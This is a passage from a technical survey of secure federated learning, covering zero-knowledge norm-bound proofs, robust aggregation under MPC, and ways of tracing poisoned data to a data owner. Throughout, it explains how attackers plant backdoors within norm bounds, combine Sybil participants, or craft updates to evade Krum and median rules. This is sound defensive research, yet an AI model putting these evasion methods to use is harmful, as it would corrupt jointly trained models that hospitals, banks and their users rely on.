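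| ELSA | Two | L2 norm, with a limit on each entry | Removed |

### How ACORN proves a bound

ACORN works with whole numbers, and a participant commits to its entire update with a single value of 256 bits. Suppose each entry $x$ has to lie between −10 and 10. This is true exactly when $100-x^2$ is not negative, which the participant can prove by writing the difference as a sum of squares. That could take four squares, but ACORN manages with three by multiplying the difference by 4 and adding 1. Any positive number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of three squares. The participant therefore looks for whole numbers $u$, $v$ and $w$ such that

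$$(2x)^2+u^2+v^2+w^2=401.$$

For $x=3$, it can use 18, 5 and 4, because 36 + 324 + 25 + 16 = 401. For $x=11$, the first square alone is 484, which exceeds 401, so there is no solution.

A cheating participant may, however, find a solution modulo a prime. With the prime 10,007 and $x=100$, it can enter 20, 5 and 2, since $(2x)^2 + 20^2 + 5^2 + 2^2 = 40{,}429$, which is 401 modulo 10,007. The participant therefore also has to prove that none of the four numbers it squares is too large. If they all lie between −50 and 50, their squares add up to at most 10,000 and cannot wrap around.

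ACORN's range proof now needs a second range proof inside it, but this one can be very rough because the real prime is larger than $2^{250}$. In simplified form, the server picks about half of the numbers at random, and the participant reveals the sum of those numbers plus a mask of limited size. If one number is enormous, the sum with it and the sum without it cannot both be small. Each random selection therefore has at least an even chance of exposing it, and the chance of escaping 100 selections is below one in $10^{30}$. Honest sums can be much larger than any single number, so the server has to allow a wide margin, which is a factor of about 2.6 million for an update with 262,144 entries. Numbers that should have 16 bits could then be as large as about $10^{11}$, but they would have to reach about $10^{37}$ to wrap around.

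Each entry has its own equation, but the participant can prove them all together. After the participant has committed, the server draws a random number $\tau$. The participant multiplies the equations by 1, $\tau$, $\tau^2$ and so on, adds them up, and proves only the sum. A false equation would almost certainly make the sum false too, for the same reason as in the polynomial checks of HOLMES and Arc.

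What remains is a claim about an inner product, the number that results from multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. ACORN proves it with Bulletproofs, a method that repeatedly halves the lists. Suppose the hidden lists are (3, 2) and (4, 5), with an inner product of 12 + 10 = 22. The participant first commits to the cross products 3·5 = 15 and 2·4 = 8. The server then picks a random number, say 2, and the participant folds each list into one number: 3 + 2·2 = 7 and 2·4 + 5 = 13. The product of these should be

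$$2\cdot22+15+2^2\cdot8=91,$$

and 7·13 is indeed 91. To claim 23 instead of 22, the participant would have had to choose false cross products that fit a random number it did not yet know. Longer lists fold in the same way, and each halving adds only two values to the proof. For 262,144 entries, the proof takes about 1.5 KB.

The proof of an L2 bound uses the same method. Suppose the squared length may be at most 30. The update (3, 4) has a squared length of 25, which is 5 below the limit, and 5 can be written as $2^2+1^2+0^2+0^2$. The participant appends 2, 1, 0 and 0 to the update and proves that the squares of the longer list add up to exactly 30.

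### Communication and time

Bell and colleagues compared how much data each participant has to send per round when 1,000 participants train a model with 262,144 weights:

| Method | Data per participant |
|---|---|
| No protection | 0.7 MB |
| Secure aggregation without checks | 1.0 MB |
| ACORN-detect | 1.0 MB |
| ACORN-robust | 1.4 MB |
| RoFL | more than 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) |

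These figures assume that at most 5% of participants cheat and 5% drop out. If both shares rise to a third, ACORN-robust needs 14 MB. EIFFeL's traffic grows with the square of the number of participants, so it suits small groups better. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 100 participants, 10% of whom were poisoners. It reached the same accuracy as without poisoning, and each round took 2.4 seconds.

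On a laptop, ACORN-detect needs 76 seconds of computation per participant per round for 262,144 weights and almost five minutes for a million. At this rate, proofs for a billion weights would take more than three days. In full training runs, ACORN-detect raised a participant's time per round from 21 to 100 seconds for an image network with 273,000 weights. For a text model with 818,000 weights, the time rose proportionally less, from 285 to 520 seconds, because the training itself took longer. ELSA should be faster, since Rathee and colleagues report total running times 146 to 305 times shorter than RoFL's. Hiding updates from a malicious server, rather than only a semi-honest one, adds 7% to 25% to ELSA's running time.

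To save time, RoFL can check a random selection of weights after the participants have committed to all of them. With 262,000 weights, this reduces the time for an L∞ proof from 154 to 9 seconds. Lycklama and colleagues assume that an attacker has to exceed the bound in at least 0.5% of the weights, and argue that an attack on fewer would have to be extremely sophisticated. This assumption is doubtful for simple models. The logistic regression that distinguishes 1s from 7s has fewer than 800 weights, and changing the one for the white corner pixel is enough to create a backdoor. A server that checks a tenth of the weights would miss that change nine times out of ten. Bell and colleagues object to a similar shortcut in another system for this reason.

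### Backdoors that stay within the bound

Lycklama and colleagues tested norm bounds on two tasks. In the first, 3,383 simulated participants trained a digit classifier, with 30 taking part in each round. In the second, 100 participants trained a classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures, with 40 taking part in each round. Without a bound, one participant could plant a backdoor in a single round by scaling its update by 30 on the digits or 100 on the pictures. (Lycklama and colleagues use "backdoor" for any group of inputs that the attacker wants misclassified, with or without a trigger.) An L2 bound of 4 on the digits and 5 on the pictures stopped this attack, even when the attacker adapted to the bound in three ways.

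An attacker who takes part in every round has more options, and its success depends on which inputs it targets. Lycklama and colleagues compared attacks on common inputs, such as all 7s or green cars, with attacks on rare ones, such as 7s written with a crossbar or aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines colours. With a suitable bound, one attacker per round made the model misclassify fewer than 10% of the common targets throughout training. For the rare targets, the share misclassified reached 50% after 75 rounds for the digits and 500 for the aeroplanes.

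The difference arises because many honest participants have ordinary 7s, so their updates keep correcting the model. Few or none have the rare inputs, so little or nothing counteracts the attacker's small changes, which add up. Without a bound, a rare backdoor planted in a single round survived for at least 200 rounds in the digit model, whereas one for common inputs almost disappeared after a few rounds.

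Adding a trigger to common inputs can make them rare. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to the common targets, the attack's success rate rose by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and 25 on the pictures. The bound therefore offers little protection against the white corner pixel if the attacker is patient. The attacker does not need to manipulate its update, because training honestly on poisoned data also worked against rare targets. The bound mostly removes the advantage of model poisoning over data poisoning.

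Lycklama and colleagues consider patient attacks unlikely in practice. Large deployments draw each round's participants at random from a huge number of phones, and an attacker would have to control more than 1% of the phones to take part often enough. But patient attackers are the normal case when 20 banks train together, because each bank can take part in every round and makes up 5% of the participants.

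Several attackers can also combine their influence. With the bound in place, attacks on common digits failed almost completely with two corrupt participants out of 30, but succeeded more than half the time with eight. On the pictures, reaching that rate took 20 out of 40. In open systems, an attacker can create false participants to do this. This is called a Sybil attack, and it is the focus of *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024). Banks or hospitals that know each other can rule it out more easily.

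Norm bounds have better results against attacks that only aim to lower accuracy. Bell and colleagues cite work by Shejwalkar and others, who concluded that these bounds are enough to protect real federated systems against such attacks.

### Choosing the bound

If the bound is too loose, attackers can still succeed by scaling up their updates, as they did in the RoFL experiments with bounds of 10 for the digits and 30 for the pictures. Bounds of 0.1 and 1 were too tight, so honest participants had to scale down their updates and the model learned slowly. Honest updates also shrink as the model improves, so a bound that fits the first round may be too loose later.

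Lycklama and colleagues therefore set a new bound each round, at 1.5 times the median of the update lengths that participants report. A few false reports barely change the median, whereas a single enormous one could raise an average as far as the attacker likes. In the experiments, the bounds ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for the digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 for the pictures. These bounds stopped attacks on common targets without slowing training.

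The median reflects the typical participant, so it may disadvantage an owner with unusual data. An honest hospital with many cases of a rare disease may need a longer update than the others, because the model gets more of its records wrong. The bound would then shorten its update the most.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a check that avoids this choice by giving all updates about the same length. Participants scale their updates to length 1, multiply them by a public power of two and round the entries. They then prove that the result has the expected length, apart from rounding errors. With 262,144 weights and a factor of 65,536, rounding can change the length by at most 0.4%. An attacker can't send a longer update than anyone else, but a participant who wants to change almost nothing also has to send a full-length update.

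Other recent work makes the proofs more practical. *Armadillo* (2025) uses a single server, checks L2 and L∞ norms and always delivers the sum of the valid updates. It needs a constant number of communication rounds, while ACORN-robust needs more rounds as the group grows. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) ties the proofs directly to the encrypted updates, without separate commitments. To prove an L∞ bound, a participant multiplies its update by a random challenge, adds a limited mask and returns the result. This avoids a separate range proof for every weight. The protocol can also identify a participant whose masks don't match those of the others.

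All these systems test each update on its own. *ScionFL* (2022) argues that this makes ELSA's norm checks too weak against attacks such as Min-Max, which chooses a harmful update that is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. According to *ScionFL*, a defence against such attacks has to use information about all the updates together.

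## Robust aggregation of hidden model updates

A participant can prove that its update is within a length limit, but not that it resembles the other participants' updates, which it doesn't know. Defences that compare participants therefore need MPC, usually between servers that hold shares of all the updates. These defences replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which combines the updates so that a minority of bad ones cannot shift the result far. The rules act on the updates in every training round, unlike SafeNet, whose models vote on predictions after training.

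### Four rules and five updates

Suppose five participants send updates for a model with a single weight: 1, 2, 4, 6 and a poisoned −10. The honest updates have a mean of 3.25. The poisoned update lowers the mean to 0.6, and replacing −10 with −1,000 would lower it to −197.4.

The median, or middle value, is 2 in both cases. The median stays between 2 and 4, the two middle honest values, whatever the attacker sends. In a larger model, the rule takes the median of each weight separately.

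The trimmed mean drops an agreed number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. If it drops one at each end, the result is (1 + 2 + 4)/3, or about 2.33.

Krum picks one participant's entire update. With $n$ participants, up to $f$ of whom may be corrupt, it adds up each update's distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. In this example, each total covers two neighbours. The update 2 scores 1 + 2 = 3, the updates 1 and 4 score 4 each, the update 6 scores 6, and the update −10 scores 23, so Krum picks 2.

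FLTrust compares each update with one that a trusted party computes by training on a small clean dataset. Suppose the trusted update is (3, 4), with length 5, and a participant sends (8, 6), with length 10. The cosine of the angle between them is (3·8 + 4·6)/(5·10) = 0.96. FLTrust shrinks the participant's update to (4, 3), which has the same length as the trusted one, and gives it a weight of 0.96 in the average. An update of (−3, −4) has a negative cosine and gets a weight of zero.

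### Sorting, distances and division on shares

Servers can average secret-shared updates with very little work, but sorting them takes many comparisons. Since the servers must not learn which of two values is larger, they compare pairs in a fixed pattern and use a hidden bit to swap each pair or leave it alone. Computing a median this way takes a separate sort for every model weight.

Krum sorts much less, but it needs the distance between every two updates. A hundred participants form 4,950 pairs, so with 1.2 million weights the servers do almost six billion multiplications per round. *Enhancing Security and Privacy in Federated Learning using Update Digests* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reports that computing these distances took more than 80% of the running time of one earlier scheme. In the paper's own system, participants also submit a short digest, which lists the size of the largest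 entry in each stretch of the update. The servers compare only the digests, which cuts the computation for the distances by a factor of about a thousand. An attacker could send a digest that doesn't match its update unless the servers check for this.

FLTrust has to divide by hidden lengths. Servers can only add and multiply shares, so they approximate the division in several steps. To find 1/0.8, for example, they can start with a guess of $x=1$ and repeatedly replace it with $x(2-0.8x)$. This gives 1.2, then 1.248, then 1.249997. Each step takes two multiplications and can't start until the previous step is finished.

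### Revealing the distances to one server

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) avoids most of this work by letting one of two servers see the distances between updates. Each participant secret-shares its update between the servers, which use Beaver triples to compute the distances and reveal them only to the second server. That server runs Krum or another distance-based rule on them without encryption, then secret-shares the resulting choice of participants with the first server. The servers add up the chosen updates while they are still secret-shared, and the first server publishes the sum.

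The first server learns only the combined update, which is public anyway. The second server learns the distances between all the updates but cannot work out an update from them, because shifting or rotating all the updates together would leave the distances unchanged. He and colleagues consider this leak marginal for large networks.

It could matter more to a small consortium, because over many rounds the distances would show which banks have similar customers and which bank is unusual. If the second server cooperated with a corrupt bank, they could also test guesses about another bank's update. The corrupt bank would submit a guess as its own update, and a distance near zero would confirm it. The design assumes that the servers have no incentive to cooperate with participants. A version with a third server keeps the distances hidden and sorts them on shares, but the servers must exchange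 more data.

The protocol produces the same result as the unencrypted rule, so it tolerates the same number of corrupt participants, which for Krum is a little under half. Both servers have to follow the protocol. Each participant uploads at most twice as much data as without protection. He et al. did not test any attacks, and they measured the overhead, which they describe as moderate, with only five participants. Five participants form only ten pairs, so this measurement is weak evidence of the overhead in a network of a hundred.

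### Fourteen rules under attack

In *SAFEFL*, Gehlhar, Marx and colleagues (2023) compared 14 aggregation rules, including the plain average, under seven attacks. They trained a linear classifier to recognise human activities from 30 people's smartphone data. Each person was one participant, and six were corrupt. The table shows the model's accuracy under some of the rules. DnC removes updates that stand out in the direction in which the updates vary most.

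| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Attack designed for Krum | Attack designed for trimmed mean | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 97% | 74% | 95% | 69% | 86% |
| Krum | 88% | 91% | 65% | 91% | 91% |
| Trimmed mean | 95% | 93% | 95% | 71% | 91% |
| Median | 95% | 93% | 95% | 85% | 92% |
| FLTrust | 96% | 96% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| DnC | 97% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 95% |

Krum and the trimmed mean did worst against the attacks designed against them, but FLTrust still reached 95% against its own. Krum also lost nine points without any attack, probably because it uses only one of the 30 updates in each round. Krum did better under most attacks than without one, so differences of two or three points are probably noise.

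One of the seven attacks plants a backdoor, but Gehlhar and colleagues report only the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, not how often the backdoor worked. Plain averaging scored 95% under that attack, but the backdoor may still have worked perfectly.

These comparisons all ran without encryption. Gehlhar and colleagues ran only FLTrust and the plain average under MPC. They chose FLTrust because it suited MPC better than DnC and FLAME, the only other rules that withstood every attack. The table shows the resources used in 50 rounds.

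| Servers | Security | FLTrust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, at most one corrupt | Semi-honest | 0.27 hours, 16 GB | 0.12 hours, 1 GB |
| Three, at most one corrupt | Malicious | 0.49 hours, 63 GB | 0.33 hours, 4 GB |
| Two, at most one corrupt | Malicious | 8.3 hours, 19,087 GB | 3.6 hours, 1,216 GB |
| Three, at most two corrupt | Malicious | 17.6 hours, 57,191 GB | 4.9 hours, 3,644 GB |

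The accuracy tests ran for 2,000 rounds, 40 times as many as the speed tests. At the same speed, FLTrust with malicious security would take about 20 hours with three servers if two are honest, and two weeks with two servers. A neural network would take longer.

The servers return only the combined update, so FLTrust leaks nothing extra. It also doesn't depend on an honest majority of participants, because it compares every update with the trusted one. But someone has to supply clean, representative data. The experiment used 100 randomly chosen records for this. Owners who train together because none of them has representative data may be unable to supply it.

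### Testing updates on the participants' own records

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) checks updates without a trusted dataset. Each participant secret-shares its update and a few randomly chosen training records with a group of servers. The servers then draw a committee to check each update. If up to $c$ participants may be corrupt, the committee has $2c+1$ members, so most of them are honest.

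The members only supply records. Under MPC, the servers measure the accuracy of the participant's new model on each member's records and subtract the previous global model's accuracy on the same records. They sort each update's scores, drop $c/2$ from each end and average the rest. They then discard the $c$ updates with the lowest averages, along with any update much longer than the median length, and add up the others. They never reveal the scores or which updates they discarded.

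Suppose two of 20 banks may be corrupt, so each committee has five members and the servers drop the highest and lowest scores. A good update raises accuracy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points on the records of four honest members, while the fifth member is corrupt and produces a score of −100. The average of the three remaining scores is 2, so the attack fails. But if both corrupt banks are on the committee, the scores might be −100, −100, 1, 2 and 3. The average after dropping two scores is then about −32, which makes the good update look harmful, although the median of all five scores would still be 1. A random draw puts both corrupt banks on the committee about 5% of the time.

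The problem is rarer in larger committees. If ten of 100 participants are corrupt, a committee of 21 has only about a 0.5% chance of including more corrupt members than the trimming can remove.

Choi and colleagues ran tests with 100 participants and somewhat uneven data. Against simple attacks, such as flipped labels or added noise, SLVR did about as well as other checks. They then simulated attackers who knew which check they faced. Against SLVR, these attackers could also set the scores from their own records to any value. The table shows accuracy after 500 rounds with 10% of participants corrupt. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

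| Check | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit based on the median length | 88.3% | 70.9% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Distance from an update trained on public data | 96.5% | 79.8% | 30.8% | 29.1% |
| Similarity to the last global update | 86.3% | 71.4% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| SLVR | 97.4% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

The gap on the harder datasets is large, but the comparison leaves out the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. It also covers only attacks meant to lower accuracy. A backdoored update that works well on clean records should score well, as a backdoored dataset can.

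Another experiment, on changing data, began with 100 participants who had MNIST digits. At intervals, either 20 of them switched to house numbers or 20 new participants with house numbers joined. Checks based on length or distance rejected these participants' updates, because training on the new pictures produced much longer updates. SLVR accepted enough of them for the model to learn both kinds of digits. However, Choi and colleagues had switched off SLVR's own length limit for this test, and SLVR might have rejected the same participants with the limit on.

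In theory, SLVR tolerates any minority of corrupt participants, though the tests went no higher than 20%. It leaks nothing beyond the combined model if most servers are honest. But unlike in ordinary federated learning, participants must share some actual records, which any two of three servers could collude to read.

Testing models under MPC is also slow. With 20 participants, ten records each and a ResNet-18 model, three semi-honest servers took about seven minutes to run one round of checks on a simulated local network and 58 minutes on a long-distance one. These times assume that the accuracy and length checks run in parallel. At that rate, 500 rounds would take about two and a half days on the local network and almost three weeks on the long-distance one. A version that scores the model's probabilities instead of its accuracy takes about half as long.

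### Finding the median by counting

The median doesn't have to involve sorting. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, find it by counting, in a network that has no central server. Everyone knows a public number, the pivot. Each participant compares its own value with the pivot on its own machine, and submits a 1 if the value is at or below the pivot and a 0 otherwise. The total shows on which side of the pivot the median lies, and the next pivot halves the remaining range. For the five updates 1, 2, 4, 6 and −10, and a range from −16 to 16, the search goes as follows:

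| Pivot | Values at or below it | Position of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Above 0 |
| 8 | 5 | Between 0 and 8 |
| 4 | 4 | Between 0 and 4 |
| 2 | 3 | Between 0 and 2 |
| 1 | 2 | Between 1 and 2 |

The result is the midpoint, 1.5, which is half a unit from the true median. Further steps would bring it closer.

Participants secret-share their answers. Like the servers in Prio, the parties that receive the shares check that each answer is 0 or 1. They replace any invalid answer with 0. A corrupt participant can still lie, but it can change each count by at most 1.

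To spread the work, a random draw at the start assigns participants to small committees arranged as a tree. Each participant sends its shares to a committee at the bottom, which adds up the answers and passes fresh shares of the sum to the committee above. The committee at the top adds random noise for differential privacy, reveals the noisy count and sends the next pivot back down.

Giskard requires that fewer than a quarter of all participants, and fewer than a quarter of the members of every committee, are corrupt. The median itself would tolerate almost half, but the committees' protocol does not. Since the committees are chosen at random, they have to be large enough that a committee with a quarter or more corrupt members is extremely unlikely. The closer the corrupt share of the network gets to a quarter, the larger the committees have to be.

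The share of corrupt participants has a big effect on how much data participants must send and receive. Touat and colleagues calculated the amounts for a million participants from the number of values their software would send, without running a network of that size. The busiest participant would send and receive 146 GB if 5% of the network is corrupt, 1.99 TB at 10% and 3,090 TB at 20%. If a single committee did all the work, each member would handle about 310 times as much data as in Giskard at 5% and 14 times as much at 20%. The paper's headline saving of almost three orders of magnitude applies when 1% are corrupt.

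These figures are for computing the median of a single number in ten steps. The amount of data grows in proportion to the number of weights, so at 10% corruption, a model with 10,000 weights would require the busiest participant to send about 20,000 TB per round. The design can handle many participants, at least in theory, but not models of useful size.

Giskard also reveals a noisy count for every weight at every step. The noise must be large because the privacy guarantee covers all the counts together. By the paper's formula, 10,000 weights and 100 rounds of ten steps require noise with a standard deviation of about 2,200 participants, even for a fairly weak guarantee of $\epsilon\approx7.8$. That much noise is tolerable with a million people, but it would be far larger than any count 20 banks could produce.

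### Honest participants with unusual updates

Robust rules also exclude honest participants whose data is unusual, which is the main objection to them. Suppose only one of 20 hospitals treats a rare disease, and one weight in the model matters only for that disease. This hospital's update raises the weight by 5, and the other updates do not change it. The mean change is 0.25, so averaging lets the model gradually learn about the disease, but the median is 0 in every round, so a model trained with the median never learns about it.

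The median should block the white-pixel backdoor for the same reason. Only the corrupt owner's images change the corner pixel's weight. A rule that uses only the updates cannot distinguish this owner from the hospital.

Uneven data also gives attackers more room. Touat and colleagues prove that with $n$ participants, $f$ of them corrupt, the distance between their median and the mean of the honest values is, apart from rounding and privacy noise, at most

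$$\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{\lceil n/2\rceil-f}}$$

standard deviations of the honest values. For ten corrupt participants out of 100, this is 1.5 standard deviations. If the honest participants differ more, each standard deviation is larger, and so is the possible damage.

In their unencrypted tests with 25 corrupt participants out of 100, a model trained with median aggregation reached 97% accuracy on MNIST under one strong attack when all participants had nearly the same mix of digits. When about half of them had mostly one digit, accuracy under the same attack fell to 18%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 57% to 21% with only moderately uneven data.

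Some researchers respond by averaging small random groups of updates and then applying the robust rule to the group averages, which vary less than individual updates. But a corrupt participant spoils its whole group's average, so the rule tolerates fewer corrupt participants. The two-server protocol is compatible with rules of this kind.

More elaborate rules can also help. CAF, which repeatedly reduces the weight of updates that stand out, reached 97% in the test where the median got 18%, but Touat and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for MPC.

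SLVR scores an update by its effect on other participants' records rather than by the update's own values. This helps if some of those participants have similar records. If only one hospital has patients with the disease, its update won't improve the model's results on the committee's records. SLVR also discards a fixed number of updates per round, so a consortium that allows for two corrupt hospitals loses two honest updates per round when none are corrupt. These may well come from the most unusual hospitals.

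### Attackers who know the rule

An attacker can also design its update to get past the rule. Krum treats an update that differs from an honest one by 0.001 in each of a million weights the same as one that differs by 1 in a single weight, because both are at a distance of 1 from the honest update. Yet changing one weight can be enough for a backdoor. He et al. acknowledge this weakness and cite it as evidence that the distances reveal little about an update.

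A single extreme weight affects the median less than the mean. But an attacker can still shift many weights slightly, stay within the normal spread of honest updates, and push in the same direction every round. Li and colleagues write that aggregation rules based on distances or on individual weights have proved very vulnerable to complex attacks.

Touat and colleagues reply that the attackers in their tests see all the honest updates, which MPC would hide. A real attacker would have to guess them and should do less damage. But a real attacker has clean data of its own and receives the new model after every round, so it can estimate what an honest update looks like. Choi and colleagues assume that honest updates are hidden from the attacker, and their attacks still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 12% and 29% under every check except SLVR.

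## Tracing a failure to a data owner: Camel and UTrace

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can still poison the model to some extent, and the damage may only become visible when the model is in use. Suppose ten hospitals have jointly trained a classifier for skin lesions, and a doctor notices that it classified an obvious melanoma as harmless. This may be an ordinary mistake, or one of the hospitals may have poisoned its data.

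The servers take the picture and the wrong answer, compute a responsibility score for each data owner under MPC, and rank the owners. They can also accuse any owner whose score exceeds a threshold. Rose and colleagues, who developed UTrace, keep the scores of individual records secret because these could help someone find out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.

Tracing is easier for a trainer who can read the data. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) groups training records by their effect on the model's parameters, removes one group's influence from the model, and clears that group if the error remains. It repeats this until it can clear no more records. Across six types of attack, more than 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it flagged more than 96.8% of the poisoned records. Under MPC, every round would have to process the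 whole dataset, including the cleared records. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* introduces a tracing method for federated learning, for use when very uneven data or many corrupt participants have defeated the defences used in training.

### Removing one owner's data at a time

*Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* (Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues, 2022) proposed audits that trace a model's failures to the responsible party. Arc includes the paper's system, Camel, among its audit functions. For each owner, the servers copy the finished model, remove the influence of that owner's data from the copy, and run the suspicious picture through it. If only the copy without hospital C's data classifies the picture correctly, C is probably responsible.

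Removing an owner's data exactly means retraining the model without it, and doing this for each of ten owners would take ten more training runs under MPC. Camel uses approximate unlearning instead. The servers continue training the finished model for a few passes, with the owner's labels replaced by equal probabilities for all classes. This pushes the model towards predicting similar probabilities for every class on that owner's records.

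Exact retraining also has a weakness that approximate unlearning partly avoids. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute the same 100 poisoned pictures, and 100 are enough to create a backdoor. The table shows what happens when the servers retrain the model without some of the data.

| Data removed | Poisoned pictures left | Answer for the melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | Harmless |
| A's | 100 | Harmless |
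| B's | 100 | Harmless |
| C's | 200 | Harmless |
| A's and B's | 0 | Malignant |

Removing any single hospital's data changes nothing, so A and B appear no more responsible than C. Rose and colleagues prove more generally that if a model can fit both the clean and the poisoned data as well as possible, the best model is the same whatever their proportions. The servers could also remove groups of owners, but with ten owners there are 385 groups of up to four.

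With approximate unlearning, A's poisoned pictures don't disappear. They now pull the model towards indecision and so counteract B's. In an idealised case where only poisoned pictures contain the trigger, unlearning a share $s$ of the poison changes the model's confidence in the attacker's answer from $c$ to

$$c-s\left(c-\frac1K\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and an initial confidence of 100%, unlearning one of two equally poisoned datasets lowers the confidence to 55%. With four poisoned datasets, it falls only to 77.5%. Unlearning an honest hospital's data leaves it at 100%. Camel can therefore still rank the corrupt hospitals above the others by the change in confidence, although the answer stays wrong. The more owners share the poison, the smaller this change becomes.

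*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested several approximate unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models and found that they did not remove the effects of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. This is less damaging to Camel than the title suggests, because Camel only needs unlearning to make a noticeable difference. But the hospitals can't count on unlearning to repair the model after they find the culprit, and would probably have to retrain it.

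### Comparing gradients

UTrace compares gradients to trace an error to training records, without removing anything from the model. Each training record moves the model's parameters in a direction given by the record's gradient. The suspicious picture's gradient gives the direction that would make the model more confident in its wrong answer. If the two directions are similar, training on the record probably contributed to the error.

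UTrace measures the similarity by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, as FLTrust does for model updates. It does this at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and adds up the results:

$$I(z,\hat z)=\sum_t \eta_t\,\frac{\langle g_t(z),\,g_t(\hat z)\rangle}{\lVert g_t(z)\rVert\,\lVert g_t(\hat z)\rVert}.$$

Here $g_t(z)$ is the gradient of record $z$ at checkpoint $t$, $\hat z$ is the suspicious picture labelled with the model's wrong answer, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps at that checkpoint. This score for single records comes from earlier work by Hammoudeh and Lowd.

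The cosine ignores the gradients' lengths. This helps because a model that has already learned a poisoned record hardly changes when it trains on the record again. The record's gradient is then very short, but its direction can still match that of the error's gradient. At a given checkpoint, a record's gradient doesn't depend on how many copies of the record are in the data, so if A and B hold the same poison, their poisoned records all get the same high scores.

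Rose and colleagues still had to turn the scores of records into a score for each owner. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records, of which 10 are poisoned. The poisoned records score 0.9 each, and the clean ones 0.1 on average. The average over all records is

$$\frac{10\cdot0.9+990\cdot0.1}{1{,}000}=0.108.$$

An honest hospital might also have an average of 0.11, so the plain average doesn't reveal the poisoning. UTrace therefore averages only the $k$ highest scores in each dataset. With $k=10$, the corrupt hospital scores 0.9, while an honest one might score 0.4. With $k=100$, 90 clean records dilute the ten poisoned ones, and the corrupt hospital might score 0.36 and the honest one 0.3. With $k=1$, a single odd record can cause an honest hospital to be blamed.

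Someone has to choose $k$ without knowing the attack. Rose and colleagues used 32 for CIFAR-10. In a simple backdoor attack with four of ten owners corrupt, raising $k$ to 64 reduced the share of corrupt owners found from nearly 100% to less than 40%. They attribute such losses to the growing weight of clean records, but some poisoned pictures must also have scored lower than clean ones, because each corrupt owner had about 625 poisoned pictures, far more than 64. For another attack, with about 250 poisoned pictures per corrupt owner, the best $k$ was 256.

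### Making the comparison affordable under MPC

The servers compute the training records' gradients during training and save them in secret-shared form. Unlike in Arc, owners don't have to return for the trace, and they can delete their data. But ResNet-18, the network in the CIFAR-10 experiments, has about 11 million parameters. With 50,000 training records and 50 checkpoints, full gradients would take up about 220 TB at eight bytes per number.

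UTrace uses only the gradients of the last layer, or the last two layers for some models. The servers compute gradients from the last layer backwards, so they can stop early and do little more work than a prediction requires. With ten classes, the last layer of ResNet-18 has 5,130 parameters, which reduces the storage to about 100 GB.

Random projection, which is much like the random signs in HOLMES, reduces it further. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (8, 6) have the inner product 3·8 + 4·6 = 48. Adding each gradient's entries with two plus signs gives 7 and 14, whose product is 98. With a plus and a minus sign, the sums are −1 and 2, whose product is −2. The average of 98 and −2 is again 48. UTrace uses random multipliers from a bell curve instead of signs and stores 64 such sums for each gradient, which takes about 1.3 GB in total.

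With 64 sums, the estimated cosine of two unrelated gradients is typically off by about 0.125 at a single checkpoint. UTrace draws new multipliers at every checkpoint, so the errors partly cancel when the servers add up the results.

The cosine is awkward to compute on shares because it involves two square roots and a division. Rose and colleagues multiply the squared lengths first:

$$\frac{48}{\sqrt{25}\cdot\sqrt{100}}=48\cdot\frac1{\sqrt{2{,}500}}=48\cdot0.02=0.96.$$

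The servers now need only one operation, the reciprocal of a square root, for which efficient approximations exist.

The servers can also avoid computing most of the cosines. For CIFAR-10, they first sort each owner's records by the plain inner product and compute cosines only for the top 512. Looking up those records by number would reveal which ones they were, so the servers attach the values needed for the cosine to each row before sorting, then keep the first 512 rows. With malicious security on a local network, computing the cosines originally added 249 to 314 seconds to a trace, and these changes reduced that to 50 to 80 seconds. On film reviews, the shortlist missed the relevant poison, so Rose and colleagues returned to computing every cosine.

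### How often the right owner is found

In the main experiments, ten owners, one to four of them corrupt, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their datasets had nearly the same mix of classes. The table shows the share of corrupt owners that each method accused, using thresholds intended to accuse honest owners in only 0.1% of cases.

| Attack | Poisoned pictures in total | UTrace, one corrupt owner | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one corrupt owner | Unlearning, four |
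|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a simple backdoor | 2,500 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation, false labels on a group of similar pictures | 1,000 | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew, clean-label targeted attack | 500 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent, clean-label backdoor | 500 | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

Under BadNets, UTrace accused at most 0.02% of honest owners. Unlearning found every corrupt owner, but when one owner was corrupt it also accused about 2.5% of the honest ones, so roughly one trace in five would also accuse an innocent owner. These false accusations happened because the model is extremely confident about pictures with the trigger, so its loss on them is tiny. Unlearning an honest dataset can multiply that loss many times without changing the model's answer, which makes the honest owner look responsible.

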